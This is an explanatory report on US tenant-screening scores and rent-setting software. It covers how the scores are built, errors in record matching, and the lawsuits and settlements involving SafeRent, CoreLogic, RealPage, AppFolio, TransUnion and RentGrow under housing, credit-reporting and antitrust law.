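# Tenant-screening scores and rent-setting software: what the lawsuits, settlements and investigations show

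## How landlords use screening reports and rent software, and which laws apply

Tenant screening means checking a rental applicant's past before offering a lease. In the United States, landlords usually buy the check from an outside vendor, which sends back a *tenant-screening report* covering credit, eviction and criminal records. The vendor often adds a *screening score* computed from those records, which may be a number or a simple "accept" or "decline". *Rent-setting software*, which the industry calls revenue management software, recommends a rent for each apartment.

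Applicants sued two screening companies, SafeRent over a score that ignored housing vouchers (public subsidies that pay part of the rent directly to the landlord), and CoreLogic over a criminal-records check that preceded a landlord's refusal of a disabled man. The Justice Department and groups of renters sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, alleging that landlords using the software had stopped competing on price. These disputes share several problems. Renters, and often landlords, cannot see what the vendor built its software to predict or maximise. Records that never mention race can still correlate with it. And when many landlords buy from one vendor, both landlord and vendor contribute to a refusal or rent increase, and each can blame the other.

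### From listing to lease

The owner of a large apartment building may never deal with renters and may instead have a property manager run the building. The manager's head office sets policy, and its on-site staff show vacant apartments and take applications. The word "landlord" usually covers both the owner and the manager.

Rent-setting programs suggest a rent based on public or proprietary data such as occupancy, market trends and the prices of comparable apartments, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Some programs use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The manager can accept the suggestion or change it.

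A landlord that uses rent-setting software may also supply the vendor with the rents in its signed leases. These rents are *nonpublic data*, because listings show competitors the advertised rent, not what the last tenant agreed to pay. The RealPage litigation centres on whether a vendor may use one landlord's nonpublic data to advise another. Someone looking for an apartment online sees the price but not how it was set.

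Rental applicants provide personal details and pay a fee. *Consumer Snapshot*, a bulletin from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reports that landlords often spend this fee on the screening report. The landlord is the vendor's customer even when the applicant's fee pays for the report.

The vendor gets its records from courthouses, from other companies that keep files on consumers, and from the applicant. Its reports vary widely, but a typical one combines eviction filings, criminal records and credit history, according to *Digital Denials*, a study by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The report often includes a score or recommendation, and sometimes the landlord receives only that. Advocacy groups told GAO that a tool may give a recommendation without disclosing which data it used or how much each item counted. In that case, neither the landlord nor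 the applicant can spot a mistake.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how landlords use CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal-records check, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). The ruling gives a detailed account because the court had to determine who decided what. The landlord chooses which types of offence count, how serious they must be, whether a charge alone is enough, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge. CrimSAFE searches records from more than 800 jurisdictions and returns a "lease decision".

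The landlord's management receives everything in CoreLogic's database about a matching record and decides whether staff in the building see those details or only a notice that a record exists. In the case before the court, the notice read "Record(s) Found", so the on-site manager who broke the news knew little more than the family did. CoreLogic held the record but had not chosen the rule that made it disqualifying.

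The landlord makes the final decision and can approve an applicant whatever the report contains. If it refuses because of the report, it must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, a letter saying that a report played a part in the decision. CrimSAFE can draft the letter, but the landlord decides whether and when to send it. The CFPB has pointed out that renters who get no notice may never learn that anyone pulled a report on them.

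### How common the tools are

The available figures are rough, and several come from organisations with a stake in the matter. *AI + Tenant Screening*, a paper from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, says more than 90 percent of landlords require some form of screening. Rental Housing Journal's *Survey* covers 700 landlords questioned by RentRedi, which sells landlord software, and the property-investing site BiggerPockets. Of these, 82 percent said they verify credit scores and 78 percent said they look into rental history. Screening can also mean phoning an applicant's previous landlord, so neither source measures how many landlords rely on a computed score.

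The most useful figure on scores comes from a California survey of 400 landlords and more than 1,000 renters by the advocacy group TechEquity. *Screened Out of Housing* (TechEquity, 2024) put the share of landlords whose reports contained an AI-generated score or recommendation at "almost two-thirds", while a follow-up paper (TechEquity, 2025) put it at 57.5 percent. The exact figure is safer to use, but it still reflects what landlords believe about their reports, and a landlord who sees only a number cannot easily tell a machine-learning model from a simple table of points. The follow-up extended the survey to Georgia and North Carolina, where TechEquity again reported high use, and more of it among smaller landlords.

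Hundreds of small vendors and a few large ones supply these reports. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* focused on 17 of them, and the CFPB acknowledged that it could not be sure the sample was representative.

Fortune (2024) reported that corporate landlords using RealPage control about 3 million to 5 million of some 14 million multifamily apartments, or between a fifth and a little over a third. The count includes all apartments that RealPage's customers own or manage, but a customer might not use the pricing software for every building. It excludes rented houses.

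### Three laws

Federal agencies generally do not monitor these tools directly. Instead, GAO explains, they enforce general statutes. Disputes over screening and rents mainly involve three of these statutes.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars discrimination in renting, selling or financing a home because of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or familial status (mostly, having children). The list does not include poverty or paying with a voucher. A plaintiff can sue for *disparate treatment*, where a landlord treated someone worse because of a listed trait such as race, or for *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact does not require a discriminatory motive, and it matters most for scores because a screening program may never receive an applicant's race.

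In 2015, the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Second Circuit analyzes these claims in three steps, which it could apply, for example, to a landlord's policy of refusing everyone whose name has ever appeared in an eviction filing.

1. The applicant must show that the rule causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect, for instance by proving that it excludes Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones.
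2. The burden then passes to the landlord, who must show that the rule is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, such as getting the rent paid.
3. If the landlord manages that, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect. Ignoring the filings that tenants won might do.

In the first step, the applicant must also establish *proximate cause*, a link between the defendant's conduct and the harm that is direct enough for the law to impose liability. Showing that the harm was foreseeable is not enough. A vendor that left the final decision to the landlord can argue that the landlord's decision, not the vendor's conduct, caused the harm.

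The three-step test is less secure than it was. It is part of a regulation that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued in 2013, amended in 2020 and reinstated in 2023, after a court had blocked the 2020 version. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The following January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting the regulation and leaving the question to judges. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges already do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that if HUD deletes the regulation, courts will decide disparate-impact claims without a codified test.

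Deleting a regulation would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, though, because that decision rests on the statute. The Second Circuit applied the three steps five weeks after HUD published its proposal. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing and other fields. The National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed the guidance and said the administration was still moving to eliminate the standard (NFHA, 2026). The more immediate loss for applicants is probably federal support in court. HUD and the Justice Department had filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs' reading of the Act in both the SafeRent and CoreLogic cases.

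The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with records and does not address disparities between groups. Screening vendors are *consumer reporting agencies* under the Act because they assemble or evaluate information about individuals and sell reports on them. They must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports, and they must let people who prove their identity see their own files. The landlord's main duty is to give an adverse action notice. The CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement.

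The accuracy duty applies to the vendor's procedures, so a wrong record does not by itself prove a violation. A vendor can also report an accurate shoplifting charge without breaching that duty, even if the charge is a poor guide to whether someone will pay the rent.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price fixing. It does not regulate how landlords choose tenants. Courts treat some types of agreement as illegal in themselves (the *per se rule*) and judge others by their effects on competition (the *rule of reason*).

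A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Ten landlords who each study the market and independently raise every rent by a tenth have not violated it, but they would face serious legal trouble if they arranged the increases together. Shared software makes it hard to tell whether landlords acted independently, because each may have a contract with the vendor and none with the others. In a suit over software from Yardi Systems, another vendor, the defendants argued that each company had chosen the product independently and set its own rents. According to GAO, the Justice Department and the FTC told the court that shared use of an algorithm might still lead to coordinated prices, even if the landlords never communicated directly and did not follow every recommendation.

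### How much a court document proves

The claims in a complaint are accusations, even when the plaintiff is the United States. In January 2025 the Justice Department alleged that RealPage and six landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and to use RealPage's software to align prices. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), it also alleged that RealPage had monopolised or tried to monopolise the market for such software, which would violate section 2 of the Sherman Act. RealPage answered that its software lacked market-wide influence and that the government had failed to show any harm to competition.

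The government also files briefs ("statements of interest" or "amicus briefs") that make legal arguments in other people's lawsuits. In January 2023, the Justice Department and HUD told the court in the SafeRent case that the Fair Housing Act applies to screening companies. This was their official position, but the judge could reject it.

Defendants often respond to a complaint with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. If the judge denies the motion, the company faces the expense of handing over documents and the risk of a trial, but the plaintiff has not yet had to prove anything. Judges ruling on such motions let the Fair Housing Act claim against SafeRent proceed in July 2023 and the Yardi suit proceed in December 2024.

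Once the two sides have exchanged evidence, either can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it only where there is no genuine dispute over any fact that matters, and resolves ambiguities in favour of the side opposing the request. Everything else goes to trial, where the plaintiff in a civil case must show that its version is more likely true than not. The CoreLogic case went to a ten-day trial before a judge, so the findings about who set the criteria and who made the decision are firmer than anything in the complaints against SafeRent or RealPage.

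Appeals judges review the law afresh but accept the trial court's factual findings unless they have a "definite and firm conviction" that it made a mistake. The grounds for a ruling matter as well as the outcome. The Second Circuit rejected the disparate-impact claim against CoreLogic because the plaintiff had not shown that the company caused the refusal. The court did not need to reach the second and third steps, so it did not decide whether CrimSAFE's effects were justified.

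Most of the cases ended in settlements without an admission of wrongdoing, so much of the public record about these products consists of allegations. SafeRent settled in 2024. A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that a group of landlords had agreed to pay $141 million to end renters' claims over RealPage's software, including $50 million from Greystar, the country's largest landlord. All of them denied the claims. A judge must approve a settlement made on behalf of a class of renters, but the judge reviews whether it is fair to the class and does not decide whether the allegations are true. The amount is also a poor measure of guilt, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because winning would cost more.

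A *consent judgment* is a settlement that a court enters as an enforceable order. The Justice Department proposed one with RealPage in late 2025. A consent judgment sets out what a company must do from now on, but it is weak evidence of what the company did before. Federal cases over faulty screening records ended similarly. GAO lists settlements or stipulated orders (court orders whose terms the parties have agreed to) with AppFolio, TransUnion's rental-screening business and a group of five background-check companies.

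## What a tenant-screening score predicts and what landlords are told

Few screening companies have had to explain a score in court, so outsiders know these products mainly from what the vendors publish. Even the CFPB relied on public information about the companies in its sample when it studied the market in 2022.

An *opaque objective* is an outcome that a company builds a system to predict or maximise, but that the people affected, and often the system's users, cannot see. To understand a low score, a renter needs to know which outcome it predicts, which facts about her it uses (the inputs), how much each fact counts (the weights), and the score below which the landlord refuses applicants (the cut-off). She cannot work out the others from any one of these.

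A tenant score's stated goal reveals little about how the score is calculated. Two web pages from MyRental, a screening service, describe different scores with the same goal, predicting "the likelihood a tenant will fulfill a lease obligation". The older page, *Scoring Model*, describes a score from 200 to 800 and lists eviction history and bankruptcy records among its data. The current page, *TU Rental Score*, describes a score from 350 to 850 made up of five credit factors, which do not include eviction history. A renter with clean credit and an old eviction case might do much better on the current score, though neither page gives any weights.

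The outcome a score predicts can be vaguely defined. According to GlobeSt's *SafeRent Focuses on Small Multifamily Owners* (2001), SafeRent's model predicted eviction, "skipping" (leaving without paying what was owed) or owing money at move-out. SafeRent Solutions' *Predictive Scoring Model* now lists unpaid rent, lease termination and damage to the property. It does not explain how these outcomes are combined, so a reader cannot tell whether a tenant who left owing $200 counts the same as one who left owing $8,000.

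SafeRent Solutions tells consumers that property managers set the minimum score and generally publish their criteria with the application documents. An applicant may therefore learn that a building requires a score of 600, but not what would raise her score to that level.

### How a vendor builds a score

The vendor first chooses which past outcomes count as failure. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, lists eviction, three or more late payments, and insufficient funds for its ResidentScore.

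This choice matters because an eviction filing records a landlord's decision as well as a tenant's behaviour. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) uses landlords' rent ledgers from low-income areas. Missed rent was common, landlords often tolerated it, and tenants often recovered. Filing cost the landlord the equivalent of two to three months' rent, which gave landlords a reason to wait. Suppose two tenants miss March's rent. One landlord waits and gets paid in May, while the other files in April. A model trained on filings would count the first tenant as a success and the second as a failure. Filings are still informative, because most evicted tenants in the study were unlikely to pay in future, but an estimated 15 percent would have resumed paying.

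How often an eviction filing leads to an eviction also varies by place. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) cites research finding that only 5.5 percent of the evictions landlords filed in Washington, D.C., in 2018 went through. *The "Scarlet E"* (Liao, Ortuzar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that sheriffs in Cook County, Illinois, enforced about a quarter.

Next, the vendor gathers past tenants' records as they stood when each person applied and marks each lease as good or bad. It then fits a statistical model by finding the weights that best separate the good leases from the bad. For a new applicant, the model produces a probability of a bad lease, such as 10 percent.

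The vendor converts that probability to a scale that looks like a credit score. A common method in credit scoring is:

score = A + B × ln(chance of a good lease ÷ chance of a bad one)

The constants A and B only stretch and shift the scale. As an invented example, suppose a vendor chooses them so that 600 means odds of 9 to 1 in the tenant's favour (a 10 percent risk) and every 40 points doubles those odds. A score of 640 then means odds of 18 to 1, or a risk of about 5 percent, and 560 means 4.5 to 1, or about 18 percent. For a real score, *2025 Insights on Tenant Credit Scores Every Landlord Should Know*, from the property-management software company Hemlane, reports that an average ResidentScore of 680 corresponded to an estimated eviction risk of just under 6 percent.

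Finally, the landlord sets a threshold, and the software turns the score into "accept", "decline" or "accept with conditions", such as a larger deposit. If the landlord in the invented example requires a score of 600, about nine in ten of the people who just miss it would have been good tenants. Declining them may still be rational, because one bad lease can cost more than several good ones earn. TransUnion puts the cost of an eviction for nonpayment at up to $10,000. But a leasing agent who sees only "decline" cannot tell whether the estimated risk was 11 percent or 60 percent.

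### Applicants who never became tenants

A vendor can learn how an applicant turns out as a tenant only if a landlord accepts them. Suppose 1,000 people with an old eviction filing apply to landlords that use the same vendor. The landlords refuse 900 and accept the 100 who have savings or a strong reference. Five of the 100 stop paying, so the vendor records a 5 percent default rate for people with filings. If the vendor's data don't include savings and references, its model cannot adjust for how the landlords chose those 100. The rate among the other 900 might have been 5 percent or 30 percent, and collecting more data from accepted tenants would not show which.

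The same gap can hide unnecessary refusals. If the 900 would have paid as reliably as anyone else, the vendor's data would not show it, because those applicants rented elsewhere or had no lease. SafeRent's statement that "leases with higher scores are less likely to cause a loss" may well be true, but it describes only people who signed leases.

Vendors can learn how some refused applicants pay rent, because landlords have different standards and someone refused at one building may rent at another whose payment records reach the same vendor. But the vendor has to know who was refused. The Consumer Data Industry Association, the vendors' trade group, told regulators in its *Comment to Tenant Screening Request for Information* (2023) that screening companies often do not know what the landlord decided. Without that information, a vendor cannot easily distinguish a refused applicant from one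 who chose another apartment.

### Scores and filters

Some screening products make no prediction. A configurable filter such as CoreLogic's CrimSAFE only checks an applicant's records against criteria the landlord chose. The Consumer Data Industry Association says that leasing staff may see a message such as "User Criteria Not Met", worded to make clear that the vendor has not made the decision.

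A filter applies a rule that the landlord knows, although the applicant may not, and does not predict an undisclosed outcome. But the vendor decides which criteria the landlord can choose from. Georgetown Law's *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* notes that CrimSAFE put traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism, so a landlord could not exclude vandals without also excluding people who had been in accidents.

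A landlord who uses a score controls the cut-off but usually not the weights. The trade group's claim that landlords have "complete control" of the settings is therefore compatible with the objection by the lawyers who sued SafeRent that landlords could not adjust the score or make it take account of a housing voucher (Cohen Milstein, *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) advises landlords to consider flexibility when choosing a vendor, and to prefer evidence of current ability to pay, such as bank transactions, to a minimum credit score.

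### Whether the records predict missed rent

An ordinary credit score rarely reflects whether someone has paid rent, because only 1.7 to 2.3 percent of adult renters have rent payments in their credit files, according to the law firm Troutman's summary of the CFPB's market report. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022) says the agency also questioned how strongly a credit profile relates to paying rent. HUD's guidance said that no studies had established that credit reports and scores accurately predict a successful tenancy. LeaseRunner, which sells a rival score, quotes that statement in its publicity.

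TransUnion partly agrees, warning in *How Student Loan Stress Is Reshaping the Rental Market* that traditional credit scores can miss eviction risk and rent-paying behaviour. It reports that the share of consumers at least 90 days behind on student loans rose from 1.4 percent to 32 percent between December 2024 and May 2025. A renter's credit score could fall sharply over those months even if she never missed a rent payment.

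TransUnion's remedy is ResidentScore, a score designed for rentals. According to the company's own research, it predicts evictions 15 percent more often than a typical credit score in the riskiest fifth of the score range. That improvement is relative. Suppose landlords evict 60 of 1,000 tenants, and an ordinary credit score places 30 of those 60 in its bottom 200. A score that did 15 percent better would place 34 or 35 there. Even with a perfect score, which would place all 60 in the bottom 200, the other 140 tenants in that group would not be evicted.

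The trade group says that scores built for rentals often outperform credit scores and rules of thumb, and that outside experts have evaluated some of them, but it gives no accuracy figures. It also cites a 2016 TransUnion analysis in which evicted tenants had nearly three times as many earlier eviction and rental-collection records as other tenants. That suggests the records have some predictive value, but a landlord assessing one applicant needs to know how many people with such records go on to pay, and the comparison doesn't show that. Experian's *RentBureau Consumer Profile*, another vendor's marketing sheet, gives "serial skippers" a 35 percent likelihood of defaulting again, so most would not default again even in this group chosen for its bad history.

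There is less independent evidence. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) used public records to predict which properties would have eviction filings. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen property with a filing above one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using only past eviction records scored 0.76, and adding neighbourhood data raised this to 0.84. The records-only model also quickly became less accurate as time passed after training. Past filings therefore help predict future ones at the same properties, though this may partly reflect which landlords tend to file. The study did not test whether an individual tenant will miss rent.

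More recent research has mostly addressed related questions. Liao and colleagues measured how public eviction records affect tenants, using a temporary Illinois law that sealed the records. Tenants whose filings were public were 5.5 percentage points more likely to move within a year. VantageScore, which produces credit scores, reports that adding rent payments to its model identified 11 percent more credit defaults, but this uses rent history to predict credit problems rather than credit history to predict missed rent. No independent study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether credit or eviction records predict an individual's missed rent. The records probably have some predictive value, but it is unclear how much.

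### How landlords use the scores

The vendors' best argument is that landlords without reports fall back on what the trade group calls a "gut proxy". The group cites a survey of 157 landlords by Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon in which 41 percent of those with one to five units relied on gut feelings. Nearly a quarter of those interviewed in Baltimore and Cleveland visited applicants' current homes, and some landlords judged applicants by the cleanliness of their children. The group also cites research suggesting that landlords respond less favourably to minority applicants when they have less information about them.

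This is a serious argument for giving landlords reliable records and having them write down their criteria, but a weaker one for computed scores, because a landlord does not need a score to apply a written rule to a clearly described court record.

So, a researcher at MIT, tested how the presentation of a report affects decisions. He recruited 209 landlords through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each judged 25 simulated applicants. All the applicants had "fair" credit and none had a name. Some landlords saw only that a record existed. Others saw its details, such as whether a judge had dismissed the eviction case. The rest saw a risk label of low, mid or high, with the details behind a link. Converting the odds that So reports into percentages gives these acceptance rates, which include acceptances that required a deposit:

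| What the landlord saw | No record (low) | Eviction filing, misdemeanour or unproven charge (mid) | Eviction order, felony or sex-offender registration (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| Full details | 95% | 72% | 60% |
| Risk label, details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |

The labels made landlords considerably harsher towards people with records. So's explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's assessment even when better information is available. The study's design cannot fully distinguish this from the simpler explanation that some landlords never clicked the link.

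Landlords who saw full details of the eviction records without the labels accepted 74 percent of applicants whose cases had not ended in an eviction order and 68 percent of those whose cases had. According to So, they treated a filing much like an eviction. With the labels, the rates were 65 and 42 percent. The labels helped landlords notice a real difference that many had overlooked, but also lowered acceptance of people whose cases had been dismissed or settled. The labels So assigned were sensible, but a vendor that labelled dismissed cases "high" would presumably have steered landlords just as effectively in the wrong direction.

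Landlords still made different decisions about applicants with the same label, accepting 39 percent of those marked "high". The experiment can show only a limited amount about large companies because 87 percent of the participants managed ten units or fewer.

TechEquity surveyed 400 California landlords about what they receive from tenant screening. About 28 percent got only a recommendation and 10 percent got only a score, so 38 percent did not see the underlying records. Thirty-seven percent said they follow the result, and 60 percent said they review it individually. The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret because a landlord with only a recommendation has little to review. Small landlords made up 62 percent of those who followed recommendations and 57 percent of the whole sample. TechEquity argues that small landlords defer more, but with a sample this size, the gap could be chance.

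The trade group says landlords "regularly override" a recommendation. But it also says vendors often never learn the landlord's decision, so the claim needs better support than the vendors' own experience.

Consistency is a drawback when two applicants differ in ways the data don't show. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (2026) points out that many people have poor credit because they lost a job or became ill. The advocacy group CDT (2023) argues that judging people on past records can keep them out of stable housing after their circumstances have changed. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* objects that scores strip out context and encourage landlords to apply rigid rules without hearing an explanation.

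An applicant who wants to offer that explanation may not know which company produced the score she is disputing. When TechEquity asked renters which company had screened them, 3 percent named a screening company and 76 percent named their landlord or property manager.

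## Wrong records and the applicant's right to see and correct them

A vendor has to work out which court records are an applicant's before it can score her. Court files rarely include a Social Security number, so the software usually compares names and birth dates, which may be incomplete or misspelled. Requiring an exact match misses real records because of typos, while accepting a near match can attribute a stranger's conviction to the applicant.

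### How a stranger's record gets into a report

RealPage, now better known for its rent-setting software, also sold screening reports. The FTC described the company's matching rules in unusual detail in its *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018). From at least January 2012 to September 2017, the FTC alleged, only the last name had to match exactly. An applicant named Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967, would have matched each of these criminal records:

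| Name and birth date on the record | Why it matched |
|---|---|
| Antoinette Jones, 15 October 1967 | The first three letters of the first name were the same |
| David Anthony Jones, 15 October 1967 | The applicant's first name matched the record's middle name |
| A. Jones, 15 October 1967 | The initial was the same |
| Anthony Jones, 15 October 1968 | The birth year was within one year |
| Anthony Jones, 1967 | The record had only a birth year, and it matched |

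The software then dropped most records from states with no connection to the applicant or the apartment, and any with a different gender or middle name if the application included those details. It would have excluded Antoinette if Jones had stated his gender. RealPage had no procedure for checking the remaining matches, and some reports included sex-offender photographs of several different people.

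The number of strangers who get through depends heavily on how complete the birth dates are. As an invented example, suppose a state's criminal records include 2,000 people named Jones, none of them the applicant, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. Twenty are called Anthony, and another 60 have similar first names, such as Antonio. Dividing the number of people whose names pass by the number of possible birth dates gives the average number of false matches per applicant:

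| | Records give the full birth date | Records give only the birth year |
|---|---|---|
| First name must be Anthony | 20 ÷ 18,250 = 0.001 | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 |
| Similar first names also pass | 80 ÷ 18,250 = 0.004 | 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 |

Accepting similar names quadruples the number of false matches, but matching on birth year instead of full birth date multiplies it by 365. If a screening company accepted similar names but required full birth dates, about one Anthony Jones in 230 would get a stranger's record. If it required only birth years, the average Anthony Jones would get about 1.6 such records. People with rare surnames would get far fewer. For a surname a hundred times less common than Jones, the average would fall to 0.016.

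The FTC objected to the combination of loose rules and weak filters, but did not argue that every near match was unreasonable. RealPage agreed to pay $3 million, which the FTC called its largest civil penalty against a background-screening company. The settlement also required RealPage to maintain reasonable accuracy procedures and report on its compliance. RealPage said that it did not have to change its current practices and that the FTC had questioned only "a minuscule fraction" of its results. The public cannot check that description because the complaint does not give an error rate. Even a small fraction could affect many people, since RealPage sold reports to thousands of landlords and property managers.

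For a joint investigation in 2020, reporters from The Markup and The New York Times listed about two dozen frequently used screening companies and searched federal court records for suits against them since 2010. They found about 150 relevant cases, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated the Tenant Screening Industry* (2020). Nearly all the resolved cases had settled, and most of those settlements barred the renter from discussing the case. The reporters described their collection as qualitative, so it is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes vendors make, but it does not provide an error rate either. They also asked public housing authorities about screening, and 46 of the 67 that replied used for-profit companies, so these errors can also affect applicants for subsidised housing.

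### Records bought from another vendor

Many screening companies do not collect court records themselves. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company is a *reseller* if it assembles reports from other agencies' databases and does not keep one of its own. AppFolio, which sold reports to thousands of property managers, bought its criminal and eviction records from CoreLogic. In the contract, CoreLogic supplied its services "as is", warned that some criminal records might belong to someone other than the applicant, and required AppFolio to make reasonable efforts to verify them or have its customers do so.

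The Justice Department sued AppFolio on the FTC's behalf. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020), AppFolio generally relied on CoreLogic's matching and knew little about how it worked. Each company had left the checking to the other. Some reports contained records of people whose name or birth date differed from the applicant's, and others gave the wrong offence or outcome.

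AppFolio also allegedly reported eviction cases, and criminal charges that had not led to a conviction, from more than seven years earlier. The Act generally forbids both. The FTC announced that AppFolio would pay $4.25 million, stop reporting such old records and maintain reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. AppFolio did not admit wrongdoing, and said it had changed its main records supplier in 2019.

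The FTC approved the settlement by four votes to one. The dissenter, Rohit Chopra (2020), pointed out that AppFolio had done little to fix the data after consumers complained. "This goes beyond sloppy – this is suspicious," he wrote. Three years later, Chopra was running the CFPB when it and the FTC brought a joint case against TransUnion.

### One eviction case, counted several times

A report can also identify the right person but misstate what happened to her. An eviction case may produce a filing, a judgment and later an order cancelling that judgment. If the vendor lists each event separately, one case looks like three. A landlord who accepts applicants with one old eviction case but not two would then refuse her because of how the vendor listed the case.

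According to the FTC, TransUnion's rental-screening subsidiary often listed events this way until April 2021 and began to change only after learning that the agency was investigating. The subsidiary bought its eviction records from LexisNexis. Some of its reports showed an eviction filing but omitted that the case had been dismissed months or years earlier. Others labelled the sum a landlord had demanded as "Judgment Amount", as if a court had awarded it. The agencies also alleged that the company lacked reasonable procedures for keeping sealed cases out of its reports.

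The missing outcome can matter more than anything else in the record. The Real Deal's *The problem with tenant screening reports* (2022) describes Claudinne Feliciano, whose landlord sued her for nearly $5,100 and dropped the case a week later after learning that she had already paid. A year later she won a place in an affordable building through New York City's housing lottery, but she lost it because of the old case and moved back in with her parents.

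TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million to compensate consumers and a $4 million penalty. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The terms in the CFPB's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2023) are much more specific than those the FTC announced for RealPage and AppFolio. TransUnion must maintain written procedures to keep sealed cases, repeated entries for one case, and eviction cases with no final outcome out of its reports. It must also monitor disputes for recurring errors and trace their causes.

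The ban on unresolved cases covers even accurate records, because a filing can be genuine even though no judge has decided the case. The people eligible for compensation included applicants whom TransUnion had recommended that landlords refuse because of an eviction record with no recorded outcome.

The order applies only to TransUnion. In July 2026, the government accused another reseller, RentGrow, of similar practices. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that RentGrow's suppliers often grouped the events in a case correctly, but that RentGrow then split them up in its own format. One applicant's report listed 15 criminal charges across seven records, some of them duplicates. The applicant objected that none of the records was theirs. After all 15 charges came off the report, RentGrow's finding changed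 from denial to acceptance.

### Why corrections arrive late

By law, an employer must give a job applicant a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it, but a landlord only has to send an adverse action notice, and can do so after refusing the applicant. The notice must name the screening company and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute it. It does not have to include the report or identify the record that caused the refusal.

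The applicant could ask for her file before applying, but she would have to guess which of hundreds of vendors the landlord uses. Even after a landlord rejects an application, getting the file can be difficult, as Carmen Arroyo found when she tried to get her disabled son's file from CoreLogic.

The vendor must disclose all the information in the file, apart from scores, and where it came from. The source matters because a mistake corrected in one vendor's report may still appear in another's if both buy data from the same supplier. RentGrow allegedly used address histories and middle names from a LexisNexis database to link applicants to court records, without telling applicants who requested their files. Someone wrongly linked to a conviction through an old address might never have learned that the address caused the error.

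When an applicant disputes a record, a consumer reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate. A reseller instead has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did, it must correct the error within 20 days. If not, it must pass the dispute to its supplier.

Suppose a landlord refuses an applicant on 1 June. By 8 June she has received her file from a reseller, found a stranger's conviction in it and disputed it. The reseller has until 15 June to decide whether it made the mistake. If it forwards the dispute that day, the supplier normally has until 15 July to finish investigating. By then someone else probably lives in the apartment, since the Act does not require the landlord to hold it. The applicant may also have paid several more application fees.

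This timetable holds only if everyone follows the rules. The Justice Department alleged that RentGrow routinely labelled disputes about duplicate records "invalid" and neither investigated nor forwarded them. RentGrow allegedly did the same when a record had changed since the report, for example because a court had updated the case.

Some applicants won their disputes but still fell below the landlord's standard for another reason. RentGrow allegedly told them it had notified the property of the updated report, but told the property only that the screening result had not changed. These applicants had a right to have the correction sent to any landlord who had received the wrong information in the previous six months, but they had no reason to ask because they believed RentGrow had already sent it. A landlord willing to make exceptions might have reconsidered after learning that an eviction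 record was false.

Private suits describe similar delays. In *Green v. RentGrow, Inc* (2024), a proposed class action, Eric Green alleged that RentGrow reported an eviction case without mentioning that a court had vacated and dismissed it in March 2020. According to *Class Action Claims RentGrow’s Tenant Screening Reports Include Inaccurate, Out-of-Date Eviction Information*, Green had disputed the outdated record shortly before RentGrow issued the report, and a second dispute left him unable to get a lease for several weeks.

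### What an applicant still cannot see

Even if every record is right, the applicant may not know why she scored 560. The Act's disclosure rule expressly excludes "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". A separate provision requires anyone who refuses an applicant because of a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. But the Act defines a credit score as one used by someone who makes or arranges loans, so a score built only for landlords arguably falls outside that provision. Where the provision applies, the applicant learns that late payments lowered her score, but not how much each one counted.

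The right to dispute has a similar limit. An applicant can use it to challenge a wrong or incomplete record, but not to argue that the vendor gave a correct record too much weight or that the score predicts the wrong outcome. A vendor could therefore fix every mistake in its files without making clear what its score is designed to predict.

TransUnion's settlement goes somewhat further. The company must give consumers free access to everything in their files that it might provide to a landlord, which should include a score or recommendation. It must also offer landlords a template notice with prompts to attach the report and state their main reasons for refusing. Landlords need not use the template, and the order does not require TransUnion to reveal the weights.

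### Federal guidance and enforcement since 2025

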